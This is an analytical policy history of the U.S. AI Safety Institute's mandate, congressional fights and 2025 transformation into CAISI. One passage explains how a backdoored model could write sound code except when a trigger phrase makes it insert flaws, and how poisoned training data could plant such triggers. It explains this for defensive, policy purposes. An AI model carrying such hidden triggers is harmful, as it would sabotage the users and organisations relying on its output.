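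Civil society groups had a chance to put similar points to the institute at a listening session with academics, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarised that September. The summary calls for several changes:

- People from universities, industry and civil society should take an active part in the institute's work.
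- The institute and its foreign partners should make their benchmarks, risk assessments and testing methods compatible.
- Evaluations should be comprehensive and include sociotechnical perspectives.

The institute could meet the first two requests largely through its consortium and the international network. To meet the third, it would have had to change the tests themselves, for example by adding field tests like those in ARIA. Neither of the joint model tests included field tests.

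The two camps could still work together. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), found that they shared many hopes for AI despite their different priorities. Samuel Curtis's listed affiliation is the institute under its later name, CAISI, and one of his co-authors is a researcher from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its concern about extreme risks.

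### What only a government could test

The best defence of the institute's priorities is that universities and companies are poorly placed to do the same work. To find out whether a model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, an examiner needs to know which details are hard to obtain and would make a difference. Much of that knowledge is secret, so a university cannot ask for it and a company should not have to collect it. Kelly had made a similar case at CSIS.

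Once a model is public, a university or a charity can test it for bias by asking it to judge thousands of imaginary job applicants and changing only their names. This takes time and money, but no security clearance. A small government office could therefore reasonably start with the tests that outsiders could not do. Brookings later took a similar position, recommending that the office assess "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety.

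But the government lacked some of the expertise it needed, and access to secrets is of limited use to an office that cannot hire people to design a good test. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in 2026 that testing specialists were hard to recruit because private companies paid them much more.

Secrecy also conflicts with the committee's 2023 request that outside experts be able to criticise AI safety research, because testers cannot publish questions that would teach readers how to build a weapon. When the UK institute withheld its biological findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it may have protected the public, but it also left independent scientists unable to check its work. Experts who have security clearance but are not on the testing team could partly solve this by reviewing the secret work and publishing a judgement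 on its quality.

The need for secrets also doesn't explain why the institute did no bias tests before release. Its examiners already had the models, and some bias tests are public and take few resources to run. The main constraint was time, since each extra test would have left less of it for the others. The examiners had to choose between testing for a danger that nobody else could measure and testing for a harm that others could measure only after the public had begun to use the model.

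## Why did Senator Cruz and his allies attack the institute in 2024?

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked the institute because it was part of Biden's executive order on AI, which his party had promised to repeal. On 31 July 2024, the committee met to amend and vote on the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which would have established the institute in law. At that meeting, Cruz objected to government work on bias and misinformation and to what he considered absurdly exaggerated warnings of catastrophe. He did not stop the bill, but the committee accepted his proposed ban on federal guidance about equity in AI.

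### The bill and its backers

The Biden administration had created the institute without an act of Congress, so a later president could close it. MeriTalk reported some doubt that it would survive beyond 2024 unless Congress acted. Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had introduced S. 4178 in April. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists seven other sponsors, including the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds.

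The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) would have given the institute the mission of helping companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The institute would have examined systems using public information or whatever companies chose to share, supported red-teaming, and worked with foreign partners on testing. The bill gave NIST's director no new enforcement power.

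The committee approved a rewritten version that was narrower than the April text:

| Subject | April text | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the institute's guidance | "Safe" development and use of AI | "Reliable and secure" development and use of AI |
| Individual rights | Guidelines to stop AI systems violating privacy or other rights | Not among the institute's functions |
| NIST's risk framework | The institute would extend it to generative AI and help agencies adapt it | Not among the institute's functions |
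| Bias | A voluntary test programme would measure it in foundation models | The programme remains, but without any mention of bias |
| Synthetic content | Guidelines on detecting and labelling it | Much the same |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | Priorities for test facilities shared with the Department of Energy | Much the same |

Neither version listed biological or chemical weapons among the institute's own functions. The weapons appear in a separate section on the shared test facilities. A future director could have read the institute's mission as broadly or as narrowly as Kelly had read the strategic vision.

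More than 45 companies and other organisations urged Congress to pass the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Transformer reports that they included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Cantwell said it was hard to get Public Knowledge, a consumer group, and Palantir, a data company that works for the military, to sign the same letter.

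The Republican sponsors, Young and Blackburn, had their own reasons for supporting the bill, and neither mentioned discrimination. Young said voluntary standards would help innovation while accounting for potential risks. Blackburn wanted national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, in her state of Tennessee, to use AI to develop new materials, and hoped the bill would help officials detect fentanyl and improve border security.

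### Cruz's complaints

Cruz's prepared opening statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, alleges collusion between the AI industry and the government. In this account, rich AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their inventions and ask the government to save them from themselves. They place former employees in White House agencies and Congress to write rules on "responsible" use, then applaud a new bureaucracy that promises to prevent disinformation, bias, climate change and even "the entire annihilation of the human race".

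That sentence ridicules both of the institute's agendas. Cruz called the existential dangers "all theoretical" because nobody had seen AI do such damage. He was right that nobody had, but this is a weak objection to testing, because tests are meant to find dangers before they do damage.

Cruz did accept that some risks called for "incremental and targeted" laws, and gave weaknesses in cybersecurity and fake sexual images of real people as examples. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were trying to remove such images from the internet through their Take It Down Act. The institute was already working on both risks in its draft guidance on misuse, published that same month.

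Later in the session, which Forbes published as a video with a transcript, he cited NIST's latest framework for generative AI as his evidence on bias. He called the risks it listed "extraordinary" and read out three: misinformation, environmental impacts, and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases". He said the bill would write a "radical AI safety institute" into law and let it make this framework the standard for regulating AI.

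All three examples came from the Generative AI Profile, which Tabassi's lab had produced, not from the institute's own work. But Cruz's mistake was understandable, because the Commerce Department had blurred the line between the lab and the institute. The April version of the bill would also have directed the institute to build on the risk framework. Cruz's complaint fits that version much better than the version before him in July.

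His complaint about large companies had more substance. Some of the biggest developers supported the bill, Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and RAND had advised on the executive order while taking money from a foundation with strong views about AI. A senior Republican aide also told Axios that the administration's hiring of people from technology companies was evidence of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to oversee it. The approved bill would have let companies decide which information they gave the institute was confidential, and would have limited access to it. This might have encouraged them to cooperate, but it would also have made it harder for outsiders to notice if the institute was too friendly with them.

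Still, it is hard to see how the institute could have protected large companies from competition. It could not shut out small firms by requiring an expensive licence, as a regulator can, and a start-up could have ignored its advice and released its model anyway. The danger would have been greater if large customers or other agencies had begun to insist on the guidance, as Kelly hoped customers would, because a small developer might have struggled to pay for the tests. Cruz did not make this more careful argument, though it would have strengthened his case.

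Cruz also claimed that White House political officials and "members of big tech" ran the institute. Vice President Harris had announced it, and Kelly had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House. But Kelly worked within NIST, and the bill would have made the institute less dependent on the White House by giving it a basis in law that a president could not remove by order. A senator worried about presidential control therefore had more reason to amend the bill than to prefer no law.

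Cruz had a stronger case when he asked what the administration had agreed with other governments. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* reports that he complained of getting "zero" specifics about an AI agreement with Britain, and feared that officials would use such agreements to bring European regulation into American policy. Cantwell answered that the agreements were not binding and let the United States promote its own interests abroad. Her answer addresses the fear of secret regulation fairly well, but it does not explain why Congress should have to do without the details.

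Cruz raised the issue of foreign influence again in November, in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He suggested that a British research centre's political activities fell under the US law that requires foreign agents to register. As part of his evidence, he cited an AI safety conference that the centre and the UK institute were holding in San Francisco, starting on the day the international network's first meeting ended. The timing shows that people at the two events wanted to meet each other, but it does not show that the centre controlled American policy.

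Cruz's last complaint was that regulation would help China overtake the United States. He said the American economy had become nearly 50 per cent larger than the European Union's over three decades, and credited the light regulation of the internet that began under President Clinton. The two economies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is poor evidence about AI. It is an even weaker argument against voluntary testing, which, as Cantwell pointed out, would place no new requirement on companies. The approved bill also barred organisations controlled by the Chinese government from using the institute's resources.

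### What happened to his amendments

Cruz filed dozens of amendments before the session. The table lists those that bore most directly on the institute and its bill.

| Cruz's proposal | What it would have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of the whole bill | Stopped regulations based on Biden's order, the AI Bill of Rights or similar documents for ten years | Not adopted |
| Environmental assessments | Stopped agencies from imposing environmental or climate assessments on AI | Failed, 14–12 |
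| Repeal | Cancelled Biden's executive order | Failed, 14–12 |
| International agreements | Required both houses of Congress to approve agreements on AI | Failed; Young was the only Republican against |
| Temporary fellows | Put checks on outsiders who do AI work for agencies | Accepted |
| Equity | Banned federal policies and guidance that promote certain ideas about race, sex and fairness in AI | Accepted |

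The environmental amendment addressed a requirement that the bill did not contain. Cruz argued that agencies would adopt NIST's framework and then demand an environmental assessment for every AI product. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) went further and said the bill itself would require such assessments. The approved text does not require them and mentions environmental impact only as a possible subject for a competition to improve manufacturing.

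The Republican senators Young, Wicker and Blackburn voted to repeal Biden's order even though they were sponsoring a law to preserve the institute. They evidently thought the government could test AI models without keeping the rest of Biden's policy, whereas Cruz treated the two as one project.

Cantwell did not separate them very well either. She told the committee that none of the legislation mentioned the order apart from Cruz's amendment. This was almost right, though the approved bill cites the order once, in a passage about public data. But when she defended the order, she talked about companies, such as car insurers, that used personal data to charge people more, and claimed that Uber had raised prices for customers whose phone batteries were low. The institute had no programme on unfair prices, and senators would have learned little about its work from this debate.

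The amendment on fellows reflected Cruz's worry about capture. Contractors, consultants and other outsiders would have had to certify that they would not perform work that only the government should do, and each agency's inspector general would have checked every year who was paying them. Nextgov described the amendment as a ban on people linked to large technology companies, which overstates it. The requirements are sensible precautions for an office that depends on experts from the industry it examines, but they would not have applied to people the institute hired as government employees.

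### The ban on equity guidance

The equity amendment became section 304 of the approved bill. It would have required the President, within seven days of the bill becoming law, to issue a directive forbidding any agency policy or guidance that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 ideas. The first nine are about race and sex in general, including the ideas that one race is inherently superior to another and that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist.

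The other four are about AI:

- Automated systems "should be designed in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts".
- Developers and users should modify input data to prevent disparate impacts.
- They should "conduct disparate impact or equity impact assessments prior to deployment".
- Agencies should review input data to make sure that the technology fits their own view of "what constitutes bias or misinformation" and never contradicts the government's position.

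A rule has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but affects one group more than another. For example, hiring software that rejects people who have been out of work for more than a year may reject more women than men, because more women stop work to look after children. Section 304 would have barred NIST from recommending that a company assess the software's effect on women before using it, if the purpose was to make the system more equitable. NIST could still have advised the company to check that the software predicted good performance.

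Because the ban covered recommendations as well as rules, it would have applied to NIST's voluntary guidance. NIST would probably have had to remove much of the Profile's advice on measuring and reducing harmful bias, including the suggestion to re-sample data. Although the amendment was attached to the institute's bill, the institute itself would have had much less to change, because section 304 did not affect tests for bioweapons or cyber attacks. But the section might have prevented the bias tests that Biden's memorandum allowed three months later.

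Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had contributed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the damage would go much further. He wrote that the amendment would destroy Cantwell's bill and gut Biden's order, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, and "any future action by the federal govt on AI", according to IT Brew (2024). That last claim is exaggerated, because the government could still have worked on weapons, privacy or deepfakes. But his civil rights objection is strong. If an agency may not even recommend checking for unequal effects, a company can discriminate without knowing it, and the people it turns away may never find out why.

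Dean Ball gave a qualified defence of the amendment in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought the first nine clauses read more like a series of tweets than a law. In his view, the real target was the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the harm that an automated system might do, which several states were considering making compulsory. Ball accepted that such studies could have legitimate uses, and that language models showed racial bias. Some had classified speakers of African American English as unintelligent or criminal, for example. He had three main objections to compulsory assessments:

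1. Unequal results do not prove discrimination, because they may reflect differences in the world that the company did not create.
2. A fair assessment should compare the software with the people who would otherwise make the decision. A biased program may still be an improvement on a more biased manager.
3. A business can use a general chatbot for dozens of tasks, and most businesses are poorly equipped to study bias in each one. Under a failed Connecticut bill, he argued, even plumbers might have needed assessments.

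The second point is good, and a well-designed assessment would include the comparison. The third is a serious problem for small firms. But Ball argued mainly against compulsory paperwork, while section 304 would also have banned voluntary advice. NIST could not have recommended even a short check that met all his objections if the check was meant to prevent disparate impacts.

The final clause is the easiest to defend. A government that decides what counts as misinformation in training data could influence what chatbots tell millions of people, including what they say about the government. Trump expressed a similar concern in January 2025 when he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias" (Fortune, 2025). Cruz combined this reasonable limit on political control with a ban on advice about a different issue, unequal treatment.

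Democrats had a majority on the committee, but when Klobuchar moved to approve the bill, they did not explain why they accepted the amendment. Her motion already included two of Cruz's amendments, and the committee passed the whole bill by voice vote, so no senator had to go on record for or against the equity ban.

The Democrats most likely accepted the ban as part of a bargain. Cantwell and Cruz had been negotiating over which bills the committee would consider and how to change them. The session had already been delayed several times, and votes on dozens of amendments could have taken hours. The Democrats could also expect another chance to remove the ban, because the bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House. The concession made some sense as a way to keep the bill moving. To save the institute, however, the committee had approved a ban on much of NIST's fairness work, although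 the institute itself did almost none of that work.

### The Republican platform and the end of the bills

Cruz told the committee that Trump, if re-elected, would probably rescind Biden's order on his first day. The Republican Party had just made repeal official policy in its platform, which its executive committee voted for on 8 July 2024 and convention delegates adopted a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. Fortune (2024) reports that Republicans used the platform to promise repeal of the order, which they called dangerous and said held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. They would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

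The passage does not mention the institute or the testing of frontier models. Its two complaints, about innovation and left-wing ideas, are similar to Cruz's. Trump had been making similar promises since the previous winter. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Other leading Republicans had made parts of the same case. On 11 July, Axios (2024) reported that Senator J.D. Vance, soon to be Trump's running mate, was sceptical of AI regulation because he thought it would entrench the largest companies. Axios had also reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was responsible for removing civil rights language about AI from a privacy bill. Neither report mentions the institute. Republicans with these concerns would have had them about many parts of Biden's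 AI policy even if NIST had never opened an office to test frontier models.

The House Science Committee met on nine AI bills on 11 September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024). The House's counterpart to S. 4178, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, was narrower than the Senate bill. It concentrated on the office at NIST and left out the prize competitions and public datasets. Its title did not include the word "safety". The Senate's drafters had already replaced "safe" with "reliable and secure", and Cantwell talked about reliability several times when she introduced her bill. Even the institute's supporters seem to have concluded that it would be easier to defend under another description.

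Neither bill became law. Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Axios (2024) in July that Congress was always most likely to compromise on AI after the election, in November and December. Cantwell did not formally report S. 4178 to the full Senate until 18 December, four and a half months after her committee approved it. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* records no vote by either chamber after that. The Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and its unfinished bills lapsed.

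Lack of time partly explains why the bill did not pass, but the election had also changed what each side could gain. Trump had won and Republicans were about to take control of the Senate, which put Cruz in line to chair the committee. He had little reason to help pass a Democratic chair's bill in her last weeks in the post when he could soon write his own. Democrats who wanted to protect the institute would have had to accept section 304 or reopen the argument about it. When Trump took office, Congress still had not passed a law authorizing the institute.

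## What did the Trump administration remove and keep in 2025?

The Trump administration kept the institute open and preserved its tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities and its role as the AI industry's contact in government. But it removed the word "safety" from the institute's name, dropped work on discrimination from the consortium's agreement, and told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework. It made these changes through six documents between January and July 2025. Its stated reasons often concerned political slant in AI systems, which neither of the institute's tests of unreleased models had examined.

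### The January orders

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked Biden-era actions. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI.

The institute stayed open after the repeal because Biden's order had not created it, but the repeal put much of NIST's recent work in doubt. Trump told two senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. He also told his National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. That review included the October 2024 memorandum, which had given the institute its most detailed instructions and allowed it to test for discrimination.

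Three days later Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which dealt only with AI. It calls for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" but defines neither phrase. It makes American dominance in AI the government's policy, for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Officials had to look for anything done under Biden's order that might conflict with or obstruct this policy, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind it. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

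Tests of whether an AI model helps people make bioweapons could easily pass this review, since national security was one of its aims. Advice on discrimination was more likely to be cancelled. A supporter could argue that hiring software that wrongly rejects good workers makes the economy less competitive, but an official who saw the advice as a social agenda had grounds to cancel it. The review covered the Generative AI Profile and the institute's misuse guidance, both of which NIST had written in response to Biden's order. It did not cover the original risk framework, which came out nine months before that order and which Trump dealt with separately in July.

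The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The office issued new versions that spring. Loeb & Loeb's *What to Know About America's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes their titles, which refer to accelerating federal use of AI through "Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust". The mention of public trust recalls the strategic vision's argument that trust leads to adoption.

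### Job cuts planned and carried out

Elizabeth Kelly announced in early February that she was leaving the institute. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left, so neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head. Kelly said in her farewell message that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill or expertise (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). The same month, the government left the institute's staff out of an international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance called for less regulation.

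On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about one in seven of its staff. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff who ran the CHIPS programme, which subsidises American semiconductor research and manufacturing. Axios wrote that the cuts meant the institute was "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), however, reported that the administration had not finalised the number, and that the institute's staff "could also face cuts".

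The administration was targeting probationary employees, who had usually been in their jobs for no more than a year or two. Meyer noted that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Targeting probationary employees therefore exposed the institute to cuts regardless of which risks it studied. It also made little distinction between political priorities, since the CHIPS staff, who did not work on bias or bioweapons, were at least as exposed.

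The dismissals that followed were much smaller. On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, 42 of them from the CHIPS programme and none of them technical staff, according to Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025). Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same two figures but notes that the CHIPS law had let NIST hire scientists and engineers, so Axios may have used "technical" narrowly. Neither article reports that the institute lost anyone. Some of its staff may still have left after weeks of expecting dismissal, and the February reports probably did the office some harm even though the largest cuts in them had not happened.

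In February, the institute's defenders spoke mainly about security and competition. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". These arguments had some chance of persuading the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. At his confirmation hearing, he had praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach to AI based on standards, like the one the government used for cybersecurity.

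### The rewritten consortium agreement

In early March, NIST sent the members of the institute's consortium a new version of the research agreement that each had to sign. Wired compared it with the earlier version, and several other publications described the differences. The table draws on *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) and B&T's *Trump wants America first AI in a bid to remove AI safety*.

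| Subject | Earlier agreement | March 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Skills expected of members | Included "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" | Omits all three terms |
| Bias | Encouraged members to find and fix bias related to gender, race, age or wealth | Gives priority to "reducing ideological bias" |
| Content | Mentioned tools to track and identify misinformation and deepfakes | Does not mention them |
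| Wider purpose | Trustworthy AI | "Human flourishing and economic competitiveness"; one working group is to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position" |

The new wording about bias and competitiveness comes almost directly from Trump's order of 23 January, so the administration had begun to apply the order to NIST's partners within about six weeks. Whitford (2025) described the same process in April in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, and added that NIST had faced tension between science and politics before.

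Accounts differ on how strict the change was. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that NIST told partner scientists to remove all references to safety, responsibility and fairness from their objectives. Smith and B&T describe a narrower change, to a list of skills. A university that signed the new agreement could presumably still study unfair lending software with its own money, but it would have had little reason to send its fairness specialists to a consortium that no longer asked for them.

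The deletions affected both agendas the institute had inherited. The administration removed "AI safety", the usual name for work on catastrophic risk, along with "AI fairness". The removal of the passage on deepfakes is harder to explain, since even Senator Cruz wanted to act against fake sexual images. The drafters may have objected to the word "misinformation", which many Republicans associated with censorship, and removed useful work on detecting fakes along with it.

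Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the new agreement confuses fairness research with ideology. She and her colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Compared with its responses to standard American and British English, its responses to the other varieties were 9 per cent worse in comprehension, 25 per cent more demeaning and 15 per cent more condescending. In another study she describes, only 16 per cent of AI-generated pictures of financial analysts included women, although women made up about 44 per cent of American financial analysts.

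The first result is strong evidence for Smith's case. If a benefits office's chatbot misunderstands people who write in African American English, it works badly, and the manager need not hold any political view to want it fixed. The second result is more useful than a complaint that the pictures show too few women, because it compares the pictures with the real workforce and shows that the model exaggerates an existing difference. Whether pictures should match the workforce is still partly a question of values. Smith goes too far when she treats "ideological bias" as only a cover for ending such research. A chatbot that gives slanted answers about elections is also faulty, and researchers can try to measure the slant. The agreement was wrong to replace research on one kind of bias with research on the other, because the consortium could have studied both.

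On 7 March the Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for records from the institute. It wanted communications with consortium members that contained words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias", or forms of "homogenize". The last two terms match the name of a risk in the Generative AI Profile, which Tabassi's lab had written. The group was therefore looking in the institute for work that had mostly been done elsewhere in NIST, much as Cruz had. To argue that the request was in the public interest, it cited a 2024 report in which Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused the government of trying to control AI to suppress free speech. The request shows that this accusation was circulating three months before Lutnick repeated it, though not that any censorship had taken place.

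### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

Lutnick announced on 3 June that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is the closest thing CAISI has to a founding document. In it, Lutnick complains that "censorship and regulations" had operated "under the guise of national security" and promises that such standards will no longer limit innovators.

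The statement describes the institute poorly, since the institute could not regulate anyone, and it gives no example of censorship. The complaint fits some of the Profile's advice better. If a company followed NIST's suggestions on misinformation and made its chatbot refuse to repeat certain claims, a user might reasonably wonder whether the government had influenced the answer. But NIST had presented that advice as part of trustworthy AI, not national security. Lutnick kept most of the work that the institute did under the heading of national security.

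He described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Biden's October memorandum had given the institute almost the same role. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security. It would also work with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, as the institute had begun to do through its TRAINS taskforce.

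In these tests the centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute's misuse guidance had concentrated on the same three, but the word "demonstrable" was new, and Lutnick did not define it. He could have meant risks that have already caused harm, or risks that an examiner can show in a test. Hacking fits the second meaning more easily than biology does, because an examiner can watch a model break into a simulated computer system, whereas the 2024 tests of Claude and o1 gave only weak evidence about biological weapons. The word also addresses Cruz's complaint that the gravest dangers were "all theoretical", and it seems to exclude the loss of human control. The phrase "such as" still left the centre free to add other dangers.

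Much of the rest of the statement concerns foreign AI. CAISI would:

- compare the abilities of American systems with those of "adversary" systems, and assess how widely people were adopting foreign ones;
- look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors.

A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets somebody misuse a system later. Suppose an American bank uses a Chinese model to help write its software. The model might write good code in every ordinary test, but insert a flaw whenever a request contains a particular phrase. The bank is unlikely to find the phrase by accident, which is a good reason to have a specialist government team search for such triggers. Searching foreign models extended the institute's work, since all the models it had reported on in 2024 came from American companies. The statement mentions backdoors only in connection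 with adversaries, but American models can have them too if an employee or a hacker tampers with the training data.

Lutnick also changed the purpose of the institute's international work. Kelly had wanted governments to measure safety in the same way, whereas Lutnick asked the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. The two aims overlap, because a common test can spare companies a lot of paperwork. But an office that has to both find faults in American models and defend them abroad has some reason to keep quiet about the faults.

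The statement does not mention individual rights, privacy, fairness, synthetic content, civil society or the consortium, but Lutnick kept the centre inside NIST. A week later, in slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) repeated that the centre would stay there and described the change as "plans to reform" the institute. NIST also said that the centre would keep working with the AI programmes in its Information Technology Laboratory, where the risk framework is based.

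### The AI Action Plan and the order on "woke AI"

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January, appeared in July. In a passage on free speech, it tells NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". These are nearly the same three risks that Cruz had read out from the Generative AI Profile a year earlier. By placing the instruction in that passage, the administration treated all three subjects as threats to free speech, although it is hard to see how advice about a data centre's carbon emissions limits speech.

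The instruction leaves NIST some choice. It does not mention privacy or require NIST to remove "fair, with harmful bias managed" from its seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST could delete a few phrases about diversity and still advise a lender to check whether its software misjudges applicants from one ethnic group. Or it could decide that most of its advice on bias was about equity and delete that too.

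The framework is voluntary, so a company can keep following the old version. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a guide for businesses by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that companies relying on the framework may have to supplement it to guard against the deleted risks, and that state and local AI laws will still apply. A small firm that had used NIST's guidance because it was free and official would find it harder than a large bank to pay for its own.

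The July plan confirmed and extended the role Lutnick had announced for CAISI. It gave the centre the lead in testing frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also called for the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points, which made political slant part of the centre's own work for the first time, though only in foreign systems. The plan included the centre in a research programme on interpretability and on keeping AI systems under control. Lutnick had left loss of control off his list in June.

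On 23 July Trump also signed an order against "woke AI", which forbids federal agencies to buy chatbots that display partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order defines this bias in terms of diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism". The order calls these ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI". Vice President Harris had also stretched the word "existential" in London, but she applied it to ruined lives, a more serious matter than the quality of a product.

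Companies that sell language models to the government must follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, as Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* quotes it, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump left the details to the White House budget office, whose guidance had to allow for technical limits and give suppliers some latitude.

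The word "intentionally" distinguishes this order from NIST's earlier work, which also covered unintended bias. A chatbot that unintentionally misunderstands speakers of Indian English would probably comply with the order. An image generator might not comply if its developer had secretly instructed it to put a woman in every picture of a company's board. Either could be a fault, and an agency buying AI would want to know about both.

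Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* likens the administration's approach to top-down censorship. The criticism is partly right, because a rule about neutrality that names only ideas associated with the left is not neutral, and developers who don't want to maintain two versions of a model may apply it to all their customers. But a government can fairly refuse to buy a model that spreads propaganda, and the order does not apply to what companies sell to the public. Arnold & Porter also noted that the government would apparently not require safeguards against output that the administration disliked. That makes the order milder than Trump's speech about it, in which he promised to keep "woke Marxist lunacy" out of AI models.

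### What was left of the old mandate

The table compares the 2023 and 2024 mandate with the 2025 documents. It records what the administration wrote, but NIST had not yet carried out all of it.

| Part of the old mandate | Kept | Dropped | Redefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for weapons and cyber attacks | Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified tests | Nothing substantial | Limited to "demonstrable" risks; now includes foreign systems |
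| Loss of human control | Research on control and interpretability | Absent from Lutnick's list of risks | Partly, as hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems |
| Guidance for developers | Voluntary guidelines and standards | "Safety" as their stated aim | Security of AI systems, and help for industry |
| Bias and discrimination | "Fair" among NIST's seven characteristics, pending revision | Consortium's work on discrimination; framework's references to diversity and equity | "Ideological bias" |
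| Privacy | NIST's guidance on differential privacy, completed in March | Absent from CAISI's duties | No |
| Synthetic content | Concern about deepfakes | Consortium's tools for tracking misinformation and fakes | Fabricated evidence in court |
| International work | Representation of the United States abroad | Shared safety measures as a stated goal | Defence against foreign regulation |
| Public participation | The consortium, on new terms | Civil society's place in the mission | Support for American competitiveness |

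Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, the source for the entry on fabricated evidence, reports that the plan treats malicious deepfakes as a danger to individuals, institutions and the courts. The administration therefore still recognised one of the harms that had linked the institute's two agendas, four months after NIST removed that harm from the consortium's agreement.

Observers disagreed about the significance of these changes. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Carson, who had warned in February of a gift to China but in June welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He said the remaining task was to give the centre enough money and authority. His organisation also claimed that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI had begun under the first Trump administration, which was useful to anyone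 who wanted Republicans to regard the centre as their own. NIST's trustworthy AI programme did begin then, but its testing of frontier models began under Biden.

Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a change from a vision of AI governance that emphasised long-term risk and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

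Carson is right about the testing. Most of CAISI's duties resembled work the institute's own staff had done in 2024. The agreements with developers also survived. In 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provided for tests before release. It also said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan.

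Carvao's point about accountability needs some qualification, because the institute never had much power to hold anyone to account. But it had published two detailed reports on unreleased models, and had invited civil rights groups to join its consortium and comment on its plans. In his statement, Lutnick didn't promise to publish results or consult anyone outside government and industry. He gave companies a contact in the government but didn't provide one for the people their systems might harm.

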